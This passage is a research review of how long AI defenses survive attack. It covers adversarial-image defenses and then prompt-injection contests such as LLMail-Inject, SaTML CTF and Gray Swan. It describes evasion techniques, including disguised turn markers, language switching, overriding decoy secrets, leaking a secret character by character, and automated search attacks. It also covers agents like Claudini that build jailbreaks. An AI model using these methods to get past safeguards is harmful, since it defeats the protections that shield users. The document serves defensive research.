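The designers had claimed white-box security only against attackers who don't know that a defense is present. Athalye and Carlini consider this claim useless, since any serious attacker would allow for a possible defense. They add that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. One black-box attack in the contest had already beaten the winning defense on most images, which gives their view some support.

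### Three mass re-tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. They first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed, and six detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. They then wrote a separate attack for each detector, optimizing images both to fool the classifier and to evade the detector. These attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five had added no robustness, three had added a little, and two had helped only on simple images.

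One of the ten defenses trains a network to put adversarial examples into a category of their own. It caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST that were not designed to evade it. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those that fooled the unprotected network.

In the second re-test, Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and partly broke a seventh. All seven relied on scrambled gradients. Some included a step that blocked the gradient calculation, such as a filter that cleans up the image. The attackers ran the image through the filter but left the filter out when they calculated the gradient, which works because a cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. Other defenses made random changes to each image, so the attackers averaged the gradient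 over many random draws. The designers of the resizing-and-padding defense had called an attack over that many random patterns "computationally impossible", but it reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Defense-GAN, the defense that was only partially broken, replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. The attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. A different attack defeats Defense-GAN completely in theory, but it fails in practice because the generator doesn't reproduce images precisely enough.

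After these two studies, more researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the defenses they selected from leading conferences, using techniques that were already well known. In most cases they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline. All but one of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

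One of the thirteen defenses adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. Its designers noticed that standard attacks produce images with unusual patterns of confidence, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced detection to zero by making each altered image imitate the confidence scores of a normal image from another category, while accounting for the added noise. The defense relied on a property of the attacks that existed at the time, which not all adversarial examples share.

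### A rough survival time

| Defenses | First public | Break published | Age at the break | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors | Mid-2016 to early 2017 | May 2017 | Up to 1 year | 10 of 10 |
| Winner of the NIPS contest | October 2017 | February 2018 | 4 months | 1 of 1 |
| ICLR 2018 defenses | Mostly late 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months for most | 7 of 9, one of them partly |
| Defenses from three conferences | 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | Up to about 2 years | 13 of 13 |

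Attacks broke 18 of the table's 33 defenses within a year: the detectors, the contest winner and seven of the ICLR defenses. Five of the last thirteen also lasted less than a year, since they come from papers dated 2020. That makes 23 of 33, so the median survival time is under a year even if all the others lasted longer. New defenses are still broken this quickly. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2024 paper by Carlini that breaks Sabre, a defense published the same year, by fixing one line of its code.

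These ages depend heavily on when attackers wrote their papers. All the defenses in a mass re-test are assigned the same break date, whatever their age. Carlini took part in all three re-tests, so their 30 breaks are far from independent. The dates can also be too late. The noise-based detector's break is dated to a 2020 re-test, but another team had published a very similar attack on it in 2019.

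Attack papers also make defenses look weaker than they are on average, because their writers mostly pick defenses they expect to break. This bias is clearest in the 2020 study, where Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense to illustrate a particular idea and took only one when they believed two would fail in the same situations. They did report every defense they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held.

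In the two earlier studies, the researchers had less room to choose which defenses to test. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers to propose detectors. Athalye and colleagues took every accepted ICLR defense that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof, which excluded two defenses that had proofs. Their count of seven in nine is therefore better evidence of the general failure rate than the later count of thirteen in thirteen, though it comes from a single conference.

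Most defenses have never had a test of this kind. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose a defense of this type. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In a survival curve, the untested defenses would be censored almost from the day of publication.

### A long life without an attack

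The honeypot defense shows that an unbroken defense may take little work to break. Its designers train a classifier with a hidden weakness, the honeypot, that standard attacks tend to find. Images that exploit this weakness produce a recognizable pattern inside the network, and the defense rejects any image that produces it.

The designers measured detection by the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against their own strongest adaptive attack, even though that attack could make changes about six times as large.

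Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46 with a formula that the defense's designers had also tried. Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. A refined version reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary images. Carlini recorded every keystroke, and the work took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break.

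Carlini calls this a typical time and reports that the attacks on the thirteen defenses of 2020 took similarly long. At that rate, an expert could have broken all thirteen in about 33 hours. One of them came from a 2018 paper, so more than a year passed before it was re-tested. Its survival until then is mostly evidence that nobody had spent a few hours attacking it, or at least that nobody had published the result.

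The break was partial because the honeypot designers responded by adding more randomness and further layers, and Carlini did not test the new version.

A defense can also go unbroken because attackers can't get its code to run. Carlini and colleagues narrowed their 1,652 papers to 211 distinct defenses with public code and then tried to run them. Most still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions, which left only 46 papers. When an attacker gives up at this stage, the attempt isn't recorded and the defense still counts as unbroken.

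### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted much longer than these defenses, and under closer scrutiny. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, the aim is to find network settings θ that solve

minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, image + δ, correct label) ].

The loss measures how wrong the network is, and δ is any change within ε. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the most harmful δ, and training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. Against the strongest attacks the team tried, the best networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

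The designers then invited other people to attack their networks. According to *mnist challenge*, they kept one network secret while they accepted black-box attacks, released it in October 2017, and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks the following month. Anyone could submit attacks until May 2022, four and a half years after the leaderboard opened, whereas most defenses never get one serious outside test. In a companion contest, *cifar10 challenge*, the designers released the secret network in December 2017.

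New attacks have only slightly reduced the measured robustness of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8. An attack by Uesato and colleagues, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, cut the accuracy of other defenses to nearly zero but hardly lowered the 47%. AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks released in 2020, lowers the figure to about 44%.

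An undefended classifier is about 0% accurate under such attacks, so adversarial training kept 44 of the 47 percentage points it originally gained, or 94%, after about three years of better attacks. If it kept losing the same proportion, its half-life would be more than thirty years, but a three-point loss is too small to support a forecast. Because the network never changed, the loss is a correction to the first measurement.

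Almost all defenses tested with AutoAttack have proved less robust than their designers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack to evaluate more than 120 models, so its robustness figures are more consistent than those in the original papers. Its organizers also accept results from adaptive attacks, because designers might otherwise tailor their defenses to AutoAttack alone.

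Adversarial training lasted partly because its designers claimed little. By their own figures, the CIFAR-10 network mislabeled more than half of the attacked images. Athalye and colleagues failed to overturn one other ICLR defense, a variant called cascade adversarial training. Its reported accuracy was only about 16% at an ε of about 4, compared with more than 70% for the ordinary version.

Several teams tried to improve adversarial training by adding a second defense, but made it weaker. One team encoded the colors in a way that scrambled the gradient and claimed an accuracy of 80%, but a better attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. Another replaced part of the network with a step whose output jumps when the image changes slightly, and the accuracy it claimed fell from 50% to 0.16%. In both cases, the scrambled gradient probably prevented the training program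 from finding the harmful images it needed to learn from.

A network trained this way also resists only the kind of change it has seen. For example, limits on how much each color value can change don't cover rotations or large changes to the background. Kurakin and colleagues note that such changes can fool a network even when they don't look particularly challenging to people.

The standard attacks have held up even better than this defense. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a 2016 approach, running plain PGD against several public image models at once. The altered images fooled commercial systems that the researchers could not inspect, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or accept sexual images, the success rate ranged from 22% to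 100%.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given image. The proof covers future attacks as well as known ones, so the guarantee remains valid unless the proof or the software contains a mistake.

Checking every possible change to an image is impractical. Uesato and colleagues describe how designers often replace the attacker's problem with an easier one that they can solve exactly. The solution gives an upper limit on the harm that any attacker could do. Training then keeps this limit close to the true worst case, because designers could certify hardly any images with a loose limit.

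Randomized smoothing is another method, and it works with larger networks. The defense makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that wins the most votes. If that label has a share p of the votes, greater than one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

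If color values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 90% give an R of 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or about 150,000 values. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each value by only 0.4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack that Athalye and Carlini used on the denoiser could move each value by 4, about ten times as much.

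More noise gives a larger R for the same vote share, but it makes the images harder to recognize, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images and wins its votes by smaller margins. The defense also has to classify thousands of noisy copies to estimate p reliably. The certificate applies to only one image and one kind of change, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

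### A prize for surviving

The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* dropped the limit on how much attackers could change an image. They could use any image that human judges unanimously agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A defense could decline to classify difficult images, but it failed if it confidently gave a wrong answer. To win the main prize, a defense had to survive open attack for a fixed period.

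This rule would have produced evidence that most of the record lacks, with a known starting date, attackers who had a reason to try, and a minimum time under attack. But the organizers first wanted to see defenses that could handle a warm-up of three fixed attacks. For each dataset, the warm-up had 1,000 images from the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues had used, 1,000 rotated or shifted images, and 100 images from an attack that uses only the classifier's final decisions.

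The project's page has a call for warm-up defenses and a ranking of them. The main contest appears never to have started, so the prize provides no evidence of how long a defense can last. The warm-up scores don't provide any either, because they come from static attacks.

### AI systems that break defenses

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses they studied. AI agents can now do part of this work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a student course. An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter each image by no more than a set limit, ε. It breaks the defense if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of the original.

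The researchers divided the attack into four steps. In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on published defenses. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and calculated gradients through 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full PGD attack worked on 11, or about 21% of the total. The model rarely recovered from a scrambled gradient, a problem human experts had learned to solve by 2018. An attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

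None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. As with the defenses that the researchers could not run, the old code protected these defenses regardless of how strong they were.

The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. Testing only on the simplified defenses would have hidden most of this progress, because Opus 4 broke 79% of them and 3.5 Sonnet broke 75%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

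The benchmark has two weaknesses as a measure of how long defenses last. Successful attacks on some of its defenses had already been published, and the models may have seen them in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. The researchers also warn that their copy of a defense may not use the best settings, so a successful attack on it doesn't prove that the original is broken.

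If an attempt to break a defense costs a few dollars, the defense is much less likely to stay unbroken merely because no expert has had time to attack it. Calendar lifetimes would then move closer to the time an attack takes. Weak defenses would have shorter recorded lifetimes, but adversarial training might not, because people have already attacked it for years.

AI agents can also invent new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones. The agents proposed a method, tested it, and used the result to design the next, with no human involved. Their methods beat all the existing ones. Against a safety model released by OpenAI, the best succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with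 less than 50% for earlier attacks, according to the paper's later abstract. These were white-box attacks, meaning that the agents had full access to the model. Agents that started without the library did significantly worse, which suggests that the agents with it were mainly recombining and refining human researchers' ideas.

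## A prompt-injection contest run twice against updated defenses

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's request from instructions written in the emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing text that the model treats as a command. The attacker either types the text into the chat (direct injection) or leaves it in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else (indirect injection). Indirect injection is especially dangerous when the model can act as well as write, because the injected text could, for example, make an email assistant send the user's private messages to a stranger.

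Microsoft and two European research institutes ran LLMail-Inject, a public contest in indirect prompt injection, and repeated it a few weeks later with stronger defenses. Attackers adapted to the defenses in both phases, so the contest is one of the few sources for comparing one round of adaptive attacks with the next.

### The email assistant and its defenses

Participants played an attacker who could send email to the user of a simulated assistant. A submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defenses failed to flag it, and the model then sent an unrequested message with the right content to the right address.

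Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists five defenses. Prompt Shields is a classifier that reads the text of the email. TaskTracker examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for signs that the email has changed the model's task. The third defense uses a language model as a judge to decide whether an email contains an injection. Spotlighting marks the email's text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, but does not detect injections. The fifth defense combines the other four.

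The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each of the 40 levels combined one of these models with a defense and one of four email scenarios. Attackers knew which defense they faced at each level, but they couldn't read the model's replies. The winner of the first phase pointed out that a real attacker could read them by testing the attack on their own account first.

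Phase 1 opened on December 9, 2024, and was due to end on January 20. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) allowed an extension if fewer than four teams had solved at least 10% of the levels, and the contest ran into February. The 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. Two teams solved 36 of the 40 levels, and two others solved 35. Some teams imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers' turns, then disguised them as web formatting when the judge began to catch them. Others switched languages or added random characters.

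Phase 2 ran from March 13, 2025, into April. The organizers kept two of the scenarios and updated the defenses. They installed a newer version of Prompt Shields, rewrote the judge's instructions and moved TaskTracker to newer models. They also added a blocklist to stop attacks that had succeeded in phase 1 and paraphrases of them. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions across the two phases.

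### The same detectors on both sets of attacks

The organizers later ran individual detectors on the attacks from both phases. The table compares the detectors' recall, the share of attacks each one flags, across the two phases. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Detector | Recall on phase 1 attacks | Recall on phase 2 attacks | Share of recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, first version | 60% | 43% | 72% |
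| Prompt Shields, newer version | 68% | 49% | 72% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 97% |
| TaskTracker | Lower | Higher | Over 100% |

An assistant without a detector flags nothing in either phase, so the last column also shows how much of the gain over having no detector was retained. The midpoints of the two phases were about two and a half months apart. If Prompt Shields kept losing recall at the same rate, the half-life of its recall would be about five months.

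The first version of Prompt Shields did 17 percentage points worse against the phase 2 attacks than against the phase 1 attacks. The newer version recovered only 6 of those points, so it still did worse against the phase 2 attacks than the first version had done against the phase 1 attacks.

The two versions lost the same proportion of their recall, but probably for different reasons. Phase 1 attackers had never encountered the newer version, so its 68% score was against static attacks. That score was inflated, which explains part of the later drop. The first version had already faced adaptive attacks in phase 1, so its drop is better evidence that a defense becomes less effective over time, although nobody in phase 2 was still trying to beat it.

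The judge's decline looks small because its recall started so close to 100%, but the share of attacks it missed rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%. That is still far below the 51% missed by the newer Prompt Shields.

### Why the detectors diverged

The new blocklist gave attackers a reason to change their wording, which is the easiest part of an attack to change. Attacks that got past it were unlike the successful attacks of phase 1, and a classifier trained on older examples is likely to miss such attacks. The blocklist may therefore have made the classifier look worse in the replay.

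The layout of the text may matter too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated fifteen injection detectors and found that where a detector works depends on the form of its training inputs, not on whether it has seen the same attack strings. A classifier trained mainly on chat messages could miss a command it has seen before if the command appears in an unfamiliar kind of email.

Every attack in this contest had to get a particular message sent to a particular address, so a judge can look for that request, which rewording can hide but not remove. The 99.4%, however, comes from only one judge. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested three small language models as judges on LLMail-Inject attacks, and they flagged 96%, 60% and 17%. Recall alone doesn't show whether a judge recognizes attacks or just flags too much. The same study also tested the judges on NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing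 words that often appear in injections, and those that caught more attacks also wrongly flagged more of these texts. The judge that caught 96% of the attacks flagged 42% of the harmless texts, while the one that caught 17% flagged less than 1%.

A successful injection has to change what the model is doing, however it is worded, so it may be harder to disguise in the model's activations than in its text. This could explain why TaskTracker's recall held up, but not why it rose. TaskTracker itself hadn't changed, so the mix of attacks in phase 2 must have been easier for it to catch. That shift may also account for some of the text classifiers' losses.

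### Changes that came together

Between the phases, the organizers changed the detectors, ​changed the assistant's standing instructions and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying emails, and began to clean the input. *LLMail-Inject* cautions that the effects of these changes cannot be separated. Each submission also targeted a single level, so many of the attacks in the replay were aimed at a defense other than the detector under test.

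An independent analysis gives some idea of where the second phase was harder. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, calculated how many submissions met each condition for success:

| Condition | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Defenses did not flag it | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Model called the email tool | 11.1% | 6.3% |
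| Full success | 0.81% | 0.34% |

The share that escaped detection hardly changed, but the model called the email tool about half as often, as one would expect if the new instructions made it less likely to follow instructions in emails. Teams may also have spent more submissions on difficult levels or tried riskier ideas, so one can't tell from the table how much the new instructions contributed.

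The conditions are not strictly consecutive, because the organizers recorded tool calls even for emails that a detector had flagged. Hashmi and colleagues' combined counts for both phases imply that detectors flagged more than 80% of the submissions that made the model call the tool.

Hashmi and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers to predict how far a submission would get. When they mixed the phases and split the data at random, the classifier that predicted whether a submission would escape detection had an F1 score of 0.82. When they trained it on phase 1 and tested it on phase 2, the score was 0.46. Choosing the ideal threshold for phase 2 afterwards raised the score to 0.65, which is no better than predicting "escaped" for every email, since 48.5% of the phase 2 submissions escaped.

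The attacks changed less than this drop suggests. The classifier had learned which emails got past the phase 1 defenses, but those defenses were gone by phase 2, so the correct label for the same email could have changed. The result still shows that a random split can be as misleading here as it was for Android malware detectors.

### Counting teams and attempts

The overall attack success rate in phase 1 was below 1%, yet the best teams solved 90% of the levels. Participants used most submissions to find out what worked, so the rate depends heavily on how they searched. Trying a thousand small variations before the first success lowers the rate, and resubmitting a working attack raises it, without changing the strength of the defense. The failure rates in the 2021 malware contest had the same problem.

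*LLMail-Inject* therefore also reports the team success rate, the share of teams that eventually beat a defense. Each successful team counts once, however many attempts it needs. This rate is more useful to the owner of an email assistant, who can be harmed by a single successful theft. It still depends on the teams' skill and how long they keep trying.

The number of submissions before a team's first success measures the effort needed to break a defense. It was about 89, 159 and 506 for the three detectors used alone. The hardest detector to beat therefore took almost six times as many attempts as the easiest. Recording both only as "broken" would hide this difference.

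These figures cover only teams that succeeded. Including teams that gave up, as censored cases, would raise the typical effort, probably most for the hardest detector.

Whether 506 submissions is a lot depends on the setting. Participants could automate their attempts within the contest's rate limits, and an attacker with a private copy of the assistant could test 506 emails quickly. Sending all of them to one victim would be slower and much more likely to attract attention.

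### The stack that nobody beat

In phase 2, no submission got past the full combination of defenses when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. *LLMail-Inject* gives no count of the teams that tried, so the result is hard to interpret. If five teams of similar ability had tried independently and all failed, the true success rate for such teams could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If fifty had failed, the upper limit would be about 6%.

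Eight of the 40 levels in phase 1 used the full combination, four with each model. The winning team failed on only four levels, so it must have beaten the combination at least four times, but possibly only on Phi-3. The combination on GPT-4o-mini may therefore have been unbeaten from the start, or it may have been beaten before the update but not after.

A combination of detectors will probably last longer than any one of them, because an attack has to evade them all with the same email. A disguise that helps against one detector may expose the attack to another or make the command too obscure for the model to follow. If the judge's misses and those of the newer Prompt Shields were independent, only about 1.8% of the phase 2 attacks would evade both, but some attacks are probably hard for both to detect. A combination also produces the false alarms of all its detectors, as in the Android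 malware experiments.

Even with many determined attackers, the result would establish survival for no more than seven weeks, the longest phase 2 could have lasted. It also applies only to two email scenarios and to attackers who couldn't read the assistant's replies.

### When contestants write the defenses

A year before LLMail-Inject, the same conference, SaTML, hosted a contest in which teams supplied the defenses as well as the attacks. Each defense had to stop a chatbot, running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, from revealing a six-character secret. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39 teams submitted 72 defenses, each made up of written instructions and optional filters on the model's output. The organizers accepted 44 of them after checking that the chatbot still answered ordinary questions.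 Attackers could then practice without limit against every defense before a scored round, and they broke all 44.

Only 4% of the 137,063 chats revealed a secret, but attacking teams succeeded in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense, or 51%. On average, a team held about 116 chats with each defense it attacked, so the defenses look much stronger when success is measured per chat than per pairing.

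All three winning defenses planted false secrets to mislead attackers. Successful attackers collected these, told the model to ignore them, and asked again. They got around filters that looked for the secret by having the model describe it one character at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter, while defenders can't update the filter constantly. In this contest they couldn't update it at all, because the defense phase had closed. The LLMail-Inject organizers revised their defenses once.

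Two of the three winning teams on defense were also among the three winners on attack. The same people had likewise led both tracks of the 2021 malware contest. Participants told the organizers they had correctly assumed that other teams would build defenses much like their own. The 44 breaks are therefore less independent than they look. The secret was also unusually easy to define, and filtering private information in general would be harder.

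### Old attacks on newer models

The LLMail-Inject dataset is public, so anyone can replay the attacks on later models. When the organizers replayed them unchanged, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. Fewer than 1% of all submissions had succeeded in the contest, so the replay evidently concentrated on attacks already known to work.

GPT-4o's 58% shows how well the attacks carry over to a related model of the same generation. Age doesn't explain this figure, because OpenAI released GPT-4o two months before GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model used in the contest. The 58% is therefore a better baseline than 100% for judging newer models. The attacks were about 60% less effective against GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, than against GPT-4o.

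This loss could have several causes. GPT-5 may be better at telling instructions from other text. Its developers may have trained it on these attacks or similar ones, in which case it could resist the old wording but remain vulnerable to new attacks. Some of the attacks may also have depended on quirks of the older models. For example, an email that imitates one model's turn markers may fail on a model that uses different ones, even if the newer model is no harder to manipulate. A replay can show that a dataset no longer separates strong models from weak ones, but not which of these explanations is right.

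In a separate test, 500 newly generated prompts succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the replay, because the attacks were different. The new wording makes it less likely that a model resisted only because it had seen the same text before. But nobody revised the prompts after they failed, so the test resembles a contestant's first attempt, and contestants typically needed dozens or hundreds of attempts. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was low on the first attempt but high after a hundred attempts.

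Other attacks are far more effective against GPT-5.2. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured a 66% success rate for indirect attacks on the model in a group of legal tasks. One of the most effective types redirected confidential emails to the wrong recipient, which is close to what the LLMail-Inject attackers were trying to do. The two tests also differ in their tasks and tools, so the gap between 2% and 66% can't be attributed to better attacks alone. Still, the 66% result shows that the 2% isn't a measure of the model's general vulnerability.

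Newer models do not always resist attacks better. GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5.2 but was nine times as vulnerable to the generated prompts, perhaps because it is smaller. However, smaller models are not always more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026) found attack success rates of 26% on GPT-5, 13% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8% on GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) replayed 43 attacks that people had hidden in GitHub projects to hijack coding agents, testing them on five recent models. Four of the models never followed an injected instruction, but the fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model, followed 8. Small models are a natural choice for an agent that processes every new bug report, so the weakest model in the test is also a likely target.

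Runs in which the model returned no answer counted as failed attacks. This happened in 22 of the 43 runs for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These runs don't show that the model would have ignored the injection and finished its work. Each model also faced each attack only once, with simulated tools, and no attacker was there to try again.

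## Language-model safeguards against stronger attackers

LLMail-Inject compared two rounds of attackers a few weeks apart. Researchers can also test an unchanged published defense against a much stronger attacker. Nasr and colleagues did this in October 2025 and broke most of the 12 language model defenses they tested.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the 12 defenses change the prompt, for example by adding markers or repeating the user's request. Three others retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four are separate classifiers that screen text. The last two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries the same actions again, the material it read must have prompted them, so MELON flags an injection.

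Every attack followed the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The four families of attack differ in how they produce new attempts:

- Gradient attacks calculate which changes of wording would bring the model closer to the forbidden output. They are less reliable on text than on images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and the researchers used them against only one defense.
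- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. For each case, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts and learned from its scores. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
- Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. A second model rates each new version from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.
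- Human attackers write and revise their own texts.

For the human attacks, the researchers held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they beat all 40 challenges. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and actions.

Humans and the automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the humans' advantage therefore came from their numbers, since the search ran only once on each scenario.

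Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on undefended models as a baseline. The table shows the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defense | Static attack success (%) | Search attack success (%) | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
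| Markers (Spotlighting) | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Repeated request | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor classifier | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| Protect AI classifier | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| PIGuard classifier | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

### Whether the defenses aged

The 1% static success rate mentioned earlier comes from testing the markers on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without the markers, static attacks succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the markers lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points against static attacks and by 1 point against the search. The markers added so little protection against static attacks that stronger attacks can't have reduced it much.

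The results of the human contest look similar. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with the markers and 29% without them. On Grok 4, the rates were 3% with the markers and 11% without them. Success rates per submission depend on how people search for attacks, as in LLMail-Inject, so the Gemini result doesn't show that the markers did harm. But a strong defense should have lowered the rate on both models.

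The defenses were also recent. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 sources for six of the 12, including one from July, about three months before the re-test. The successful attacks used strategies already found in the literature or on the internet, as far as the researchers noticed when they looked through the texts that the search produced.

Some of the classifiers did offer protection. Compared with the undefended agent, PIGuard reduced attack success by 30 percentage points against static attacks and 29 against the search. It therefore kept 97% of its gain, applying retained gain to a change of attacker instead of a change of date, although 71% of attacks still succeeded. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so it may have stopped some attacks simply by blocking a great deal. MELON kept 11 of its 30 points, or 37%.

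There is also some evidence that the defenses aged. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, a model that didn't exist in 2024, when the older defenses came out. Researchers could not have run the same search then, so breaking those defenses may have taken more work. The success of the human attackers weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because they too had another year to learn from published attacks. Repeating the search with an attacking model from early 2024 would show how much of the difference comes from better tools.

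The static attacks were clearly outdated for at least one model. They never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time. Any new defense tested on that model with the static attacks would have appeared perfect.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defenses, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. An injected command then can't add a step to the plan, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs only suit tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads, but because the study left them out, its results don't show a failure rate for all defenses. The 2018 re-test of image defenses was limited in the same way, since it left out defenses with mathematical proofs.

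### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a much larger contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants tried to make agents break their own rules in 44 scenarios. In one, a medical clerk agent had to keep each patient's records private. The organizers released the scenarios in four weekly waves, and 22 language models served as the agent. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded.

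By the end, participants had broken every model in every scenario. The last wave had been open for little more than a week, so none of its scenarios can have lasted longer than that. The earlier waves had been open for up to a month, but participants probably broke their scenarios much sooner. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five participants each had 924 unique breaks, out of 968 possible scenario-model pairs, and that the organizers had to rank them by speed. The tie suggests that these participants had run out of targets.

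The attack success rate still varied by model, from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

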